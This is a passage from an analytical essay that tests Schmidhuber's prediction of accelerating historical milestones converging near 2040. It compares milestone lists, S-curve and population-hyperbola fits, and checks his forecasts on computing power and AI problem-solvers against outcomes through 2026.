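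Written history also favors recent years. Samoilenko, Lemmerich and colleagues (2017), in *Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions*, collected about 17 million mentions of years between 1000 and 2016 from articles on the histories of 193 countries, in 30 languages. Between 60 and 80 percent of the mentions were of years after 1800, and very few were of years before 1500. An even spread would put 21 percent after 1800. The equal-space rule predicts 66 percent excluding the last ten years, and 78 percent excluding only the last year.

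This evidence best matches the pattern the argument needs, but it cannot show that memory is the cause. Real acceleration towards 2040 would put 61 percent of events after 1800, which is also within the observed range. The subject matters too, because many of today's states are young, and Samoilenko and colleagues say this explains part of the pattern.

Attention fades differently again over much shorter periods. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) covers mentions of 2,362 public figures during the 400 days after their deaths. The initial burst of attention faded in proportion to 1/t^1.34 in the news and 1/t^1.54 on Twitter, where t is the number of days since the death. An exponent of 1 would give equal space to successive intervals that are each twice as long as the one before. At the measured rates, each such interval gets only 79 percent (news) or 69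 percent (Twitter) as much of the burst's attention as the previous one. Beneath the burst, a background level of mentions stayed constant throughout the 400 days. These results are a poor guide to how people remember centuries, but they are another case of a steep early decline followed by a much slower one.

Individual memory does not fade steadily with time either. *Things learned in early adulthood are remembered best* (Rubin, Rahhal and Poon, 1998) reviews evidence that the world events older adults consider most important come from the years when they were between 10 and 30. For Schmidhuber, those years were 1973 to 1993, which include the end of the Cold War and the start of the Web, the best-known events in his entry for 2000. He was only in his forties when he made the list, so the finding may not apply to him. But the entries for 1960 and 2000, which do most to determine Ω, both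 fall within living memory, where the surveys show the strongest bias.

### Kurzweil's lists and the growth of population

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil tried to rule out personal bias by plotting milestones from fifteen of other people's lists together. He found that they followed the same accelerating trend. This is a good answer to the first caveat, because one compiler's wishes or odd choices should not affect the other fourteen lists.

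Kurzweil combined fifteen lists of major events, which cancels errors that differ from one compiler to another but not errors they all make in the same direction. Schmidhuber replied that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporary and presumably share a similar bias, while people in earlier ages might have seen things quite differently. The same objection applies to the lists by Modis and Panov. Kurzweil's lists would be far stronger evidence if some of them came from the eighteenth or nineteenth century.

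The strongest case for real acceleration rests on growth rates rather than milestones. The economist Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. The early figures rely on rough population estimates, but the general conclusion does not depend on their accuracy. According to Schmidhuber, world population grew from 1.6 billion to 6 billion in the twentieth century, which means it doubled every 52 years. If it had always grown at that rate, everyone alive in 1900 would have descended from a single couple living in the fourth century AD. Growth must therefore have been far slower for most of history, regardless of which events historians remember.

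Population growth could even produce a halving list if important events occur in proportion to the number of people alive and population grows hyperbolically, as in the curve that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted in 1960, which has its limit in 2026. If the list ended at the same limit as the curve, each interval would contain the same number of years of human life, and so about the same number of important events. The spacing would then have a real cause, but that cause might not operate until the limit.

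The weak point is the assumption that twice as many people produce twice as many turning points. Population figures cannot confirm this or support the particular dates on Schmidhuber's list, but they make it very unlikely that important events have occurred at a constant rate. Even if the speed-up is real, the list is not a reliable measure of it, because the equal-space rule would produce a list with halving intervals at almost any rate of events. Population and output are better evidence of acceleration than the milestones are.

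## Whether the curve can be extended, and how the dated claims stand in 2026

Even if history has sped up and milestones measure the speed-up well enough, Ω still depends on the assumption that the intervals will keep shrinking by the same factor until about 2040. Many things grow faster and faster for a long time and then level off, and one can rarely tell from the early data when that will happen.

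### An S-curve through the same milestones

Theodore Modis, whose milestone list Kurzweil used, is a physicist and forecasting consultant who does not believe in a singularity. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that natural growth never stays exponential and always turns out to follow an S-shaped, or logistic, curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. The rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. In a fenced field, for example, more rabbits at first produce more young, but later a shortage of grass slows their growth. Long before the midpoint, the curve looks like an exponential. Modis calculates that the exponential is only 15 percent above the curve when growth has reached 13 percent of its ceiling.

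Modis collected 302 milestones from more than a dozen timelines and grouped them into 28 clusters, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He was open about their quality. One timeline had no dates until he added them, another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class. He assumed that the 28 milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Halving the gap therefore doubles the change. He then fitted two curves to the change per milestone: an exponential, and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of an S-curve. Both follow the past closely, but their forecasts have little in common:

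| Milestone | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

On the exponential curve, each gap between events is 47 percent of the one before, so the gaps nearly halve each time and add up to a limit in about 2022. On the S-curve, the pace of change peaked in the 1990s and there is no limit.

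The S-curve fits Modis's milestones slightly better than the exponential, which he called a weak argument. The difference depends mostly on the last gap between milestones. The last four gaps on his list are 316, 123, 50 and 45 years, while the exponential, worked back from his forecasts, gives about 270, 128, 61 and 29. The 45-year gap runs from a cluster around 1950 (DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy) to one around 1995 (the Internet, the human genome). The exponential instead puts a milestone in about 1979, close to the first mass-produced personal computers. If Modis had counted those computers as a milestone, most of the evidence for a slowdown would have disappeared.

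His better argument was that the milestone due in 2009 had no obvious candidate by 2012. The exponential has since failed completely, because it predicts five turning points between 2009 and 2021 and infinitely many soon after. The S-curve may fail too. If historians come to rank the AI of the 2020s with the Internet, the 29th milestone arrived about 30 years after the 28th, which is too late for the exponential and several years too early for the S-curve.

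Even if all growth follows an S-curve, the ceiling may be very far away. When Modis fitted an S-curve to world population since 1900, it leveled off this century. When he fitted one to population since the time of Christ, it leveled off around 2700 at 1.75 trillion people. Some of his other ceilings were too low. He expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stop at 33 percent for the time being, but by 2025 about three-quarters of all people were online, according to the International Telecommunication Union. He also expected transistor counts to grow less than eightfold after 2012, but Nvidia's largest graphics chip grew elevenfold, from 7 billion transistors that year to 80 billion in 2022. Growth did slow as he predicted, since doubling every two years would have produced a 32-fold increase, but it continued longer than he expected.

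*Singularity Hypotheses*, the volume that contains his chapter, also printed replies to Modis by Vinge and Kurzweil. Neither reply discussed the milestone fit. Vinge wrote that he had only intuition and hope about cosmic-scale trends. He thought the critical questions were how much computation and what software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far.

Kurzweil complained that Modis had attacked a position he did not hold. His "law of accelerating returns" covers the price-performance and capacity of information technology, so it does not apply to car accidents or GDP, two of Modis's examples. He agreed that each technology follows an S-curve. But when one is exhausted, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and he calculated that physics allows a further improvement of at least a trillionfold. Modis had already answered that a chain of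 S-curves follows a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. They therefore disagree mainly about how high that ceiling is. Neither an exponential nor an S-curve singles out 2040, so the dispute hardly matters for Ω.

### The population formula that ended in November 2026

Korotayev's hyperbolas give a date of 2029 for Modis's list and 2027 for Panov's, but he expects no explosion then. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2023), he based this expectation on what happened to a formula of the same shape.

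This was the 1960 population curve by von Foerster and two colleagues, who fitted it to estimates from the time of Christ to 1958. With t as the year, their result was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula's denominator reaches zero on Friday 13 November 2026, making the predicted population infinite. That day has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
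|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.2 |

In 2000 the formula implied growth of 3.7 percent a year, while the actual rate was about 1.3 percent. Its total was still only about 11 percent too high, so someone who looked only at the totals could have thought it still worked. Korotayev dates the break to the early 1970s, and *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* dates it to the mid-1960s. A change in the growth rate therefore took about 30 years to become obvious in the totals. Milestones with a 10 percent margin are a much cruder measure than a census, so if the pace of history had started to slow around 1970, Schmidhuber's list would not have shown it in 2006.

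Hyperbolic growth requires a growth rate that rises with population. The usual explanation for that rise is that more people make more inventions, which then support more people. The formula failed because people chose to have fewer children once living standards rose far enough, so the growth rate stopped rising with population.

Korotayev concludes that the dates 2027 and 2029 mark a turning point after which change slows, and that the slowdown began some decades earlier. He argues mainly by analogy with population. The analogy would fail if machines took over the work of invention, because the number of inventors could then grow without more births. Schmidhuber expects roughly this from self-improving AI, but that claim needs separate evidence about AI, since a curve through past milestones cannot show that a new cause will replace the old one.

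The limit also depends on how much of the past is fitted. Korotayev (2017) reports a limit of 2004 when the fit covers the whole history of life and 2064 when it starts with early humans. For the universe before life, he finds a hyperbolic slowdown: from the first fractions of a second to the later generations of stars, the pace of new phases falls in inverse proportion to the time since the Big Bang. This fit is even closer than those for the two milestone lists. The slowdown falls between the first two entries on Schmidhuber's quartering list, the Big Bang and life on Earth.

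### The commentaries of 2012

*Singularity Hypotheses* also included two commentaries on Schmidhuber's updated chapter (2012). One, by the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman, did not discuss convergence. Sloman doubted that winning handwriting recognition contests would help close the gap between machines and squirrels, nest-building birds or toddlers. He asked for a robot that could build a toy crane from Meccano parts by looking at a picture.

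Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello rejected Ω outright in "Hollow Hope for the Omega Point". They argued that faster computers do not supply the right programs, citing automatic programming, which they called "wholly and embarrassingly stalled". They also thought success in pattern recognition had nothing to do with language, and pointed out that the best conversational AI of the day was Apple's Siri. They denied that the intervals between past breakthroughs imply anything about the next one, and accused Schmidhuber of picking advances that suited his own kind of AI.

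The commentators' examples are now out of date. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. No system meets the commentators' strict standard, a provably correct program for any computable function, but "stalled" is no longer a fair description. Chatbots can also hold long conversations on almost any subject. Both advances came from neural networks, which the three commentators dismissed. IBM's Watson, which they considered the greatest AI achievement of the millennium so far, had little influence on either. Their objection to the intervals does not depend on any assumption about AI, and it is still correct. Unless something caused the regular spacing of past dates, it gives no reason to expect the next one on schedule.

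### The break due in 2015

Schmidhuber had expected the radical change by 2015, but the 2012 version says "before 2020". He extended the deadline by five years without changing the calculation behind it. If the break came in 2020, the gap would be 30 years, and the series would converge in 2050.

This claim is too vague to score. Neural networks won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Either could count as the radical change, but Schmidhuber named neither kind of event in advance. His one specific guess was something like a Gödel machine, and none had appeared by 2015 or 2020.

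He also became more cautious about Ω. In 2006 he wrote that the remaining revolutions "should converge" between 2030 and 2040. In 2012 he asked whether they would converge around 2040, and added that after 10,000 years of civilization an error of a few decades would not matter much. That is true on the scale of civilization, but if Ω may fall in 2070, the argument no longer makes a testable prediction about 2040.

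### Computing power

The hardware claims are easier to check. Schmidhuber estimated that supercomputers had 1 percent of a brain's power. The fastest supercomputer of 2006, IBM's BlueGene/L, performed 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on the standard benchmark, which implies about 3 × 10¹⁶ for a brain.

Schmidhuber expected that around 2020 many computers would have substantially more computing power than his figure for a brain. The Top500 ranking of November 2020 lists eight. However, the ranking measures performance in high-precision arithmetic, which neural networks do not need. At the lower precision common in AI, about a hundred of Nvidia's A100 chips, introduced in 2020, match his figure, and many companies and universities soon had clusters of that size, so by that measure he was right. The verdict also depends on which estimate of the brain's power is used, since published estimates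 differ by several orders of magnitude.

His forecast that computers would be at least a million times faster by 2031 depends on his estimate of the rate of improvement, which he lowered twice. In *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022), Schmidhuber wrote that computing had become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941, or a hundred times cheaper per decade. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found a much slower rate in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022). For graphics chips sold between 2006 and 2021, performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years at fixed precision.

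| Source of the rate | Gain per decade | Gain from 2006 to 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber, 2007 | 1,000 | 32 million |
| Schmidhuber, 2012 | 100–1,000 | 100,000 to 32 million |
| Schmidhuber, 2022 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 16 | 1,000 |

At Schmidhuber's own latest rate, about a hundredfold per decade, the forecast misses by a factor of ten. Supercomputer speeds have grown at about that rate. El Capitan, the fastest in the November 2025 ranking, was about 6,400 times as fast as BlueGene/L had been 19 years earlier, although it also cost several times as much.

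Schmidhuber may still be right that the supercomputers of 2031 will have the power of 10,000 brains. El Capitan has the power of about 65 brains by his measure, but a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips has the power of about 3,500 at low precision, and companies had built clusters of that size by 2025. Companies reached that scale largely by spending more money, which his extrapolation did not include.

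The slower rate affects Ω more seriously. If performance grows a hundredfold per decade from El Capitan, a single machine will match all human brains combined in the mid-2060s, not around 2040, so the hardware trend no longer supports the date. In his 2022 text, Schmidhuber predicts cheap machines a thousand times more powerful than all brains together, but says only that they will arrive sometime in the twenty-first century.

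### Problem-solvers by 2031

The boldest of Schmidhuber's "trivial" predictions, that general problem-solvers would outdo most humans in many commercial fields by 2031, has held up best. "Many" is vague, but AI already outdoes most humans in programming, mathematics and parts of scientific research, about five years early. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. It got 49 right, for under $3 each on average. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts on eight AI research tasks. The model used its computing budget for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. Results are less impressive where nobody can easily check an answer. In *The missing quadrant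 in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between such open-ended work and tasks with verifiable answers.

AI advanced by a different route from the one Schmidhuber expected. Companies trained very large networks on text and then on problems with checkable answers, with little help from the mathematical theory of universal AI, which he thought would merge with practical learning programs. He also expected hardware to supply most of the speed, but it improved more slowly than he had assumed, and better methods made up the difference. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, far faster than the price of computing.

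Schmidhuber's question of whether practical Gödel machines will start a runaway evolution of superminds is not due until 2030. In October 2025, he and several colleagues published the *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and judges the changes by tests. It is much weaker than the original design, which relies on proofs, but it is a practical variant in the sense of his question. It has not started a runaway evolution.

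The success of the AI forecast adds little support for the historical pattern, because Schmidhuber did not derive the forecast from the pattern. He based it on hardware trends and progress in learning algorithms, and the many experts who shared it did not need a list of events going back to the Stone Age. An event supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Given the computing trends, capable AI was about equally likely to arrive in the 2020s whether or not history converges.

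The timing doesn't help much either. With a 10 percent margin, the halving list allows a milestone between 2018 and 2022, and the quartering list allows one between late 2025 and early 2028. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, fits the first range. The famous mathematical problems that AI solved in the autumn of 2026 fit the second. ChatGPT, which brought the technology to the general public in November 2022, narrowly misses the first range and comes well before the second.
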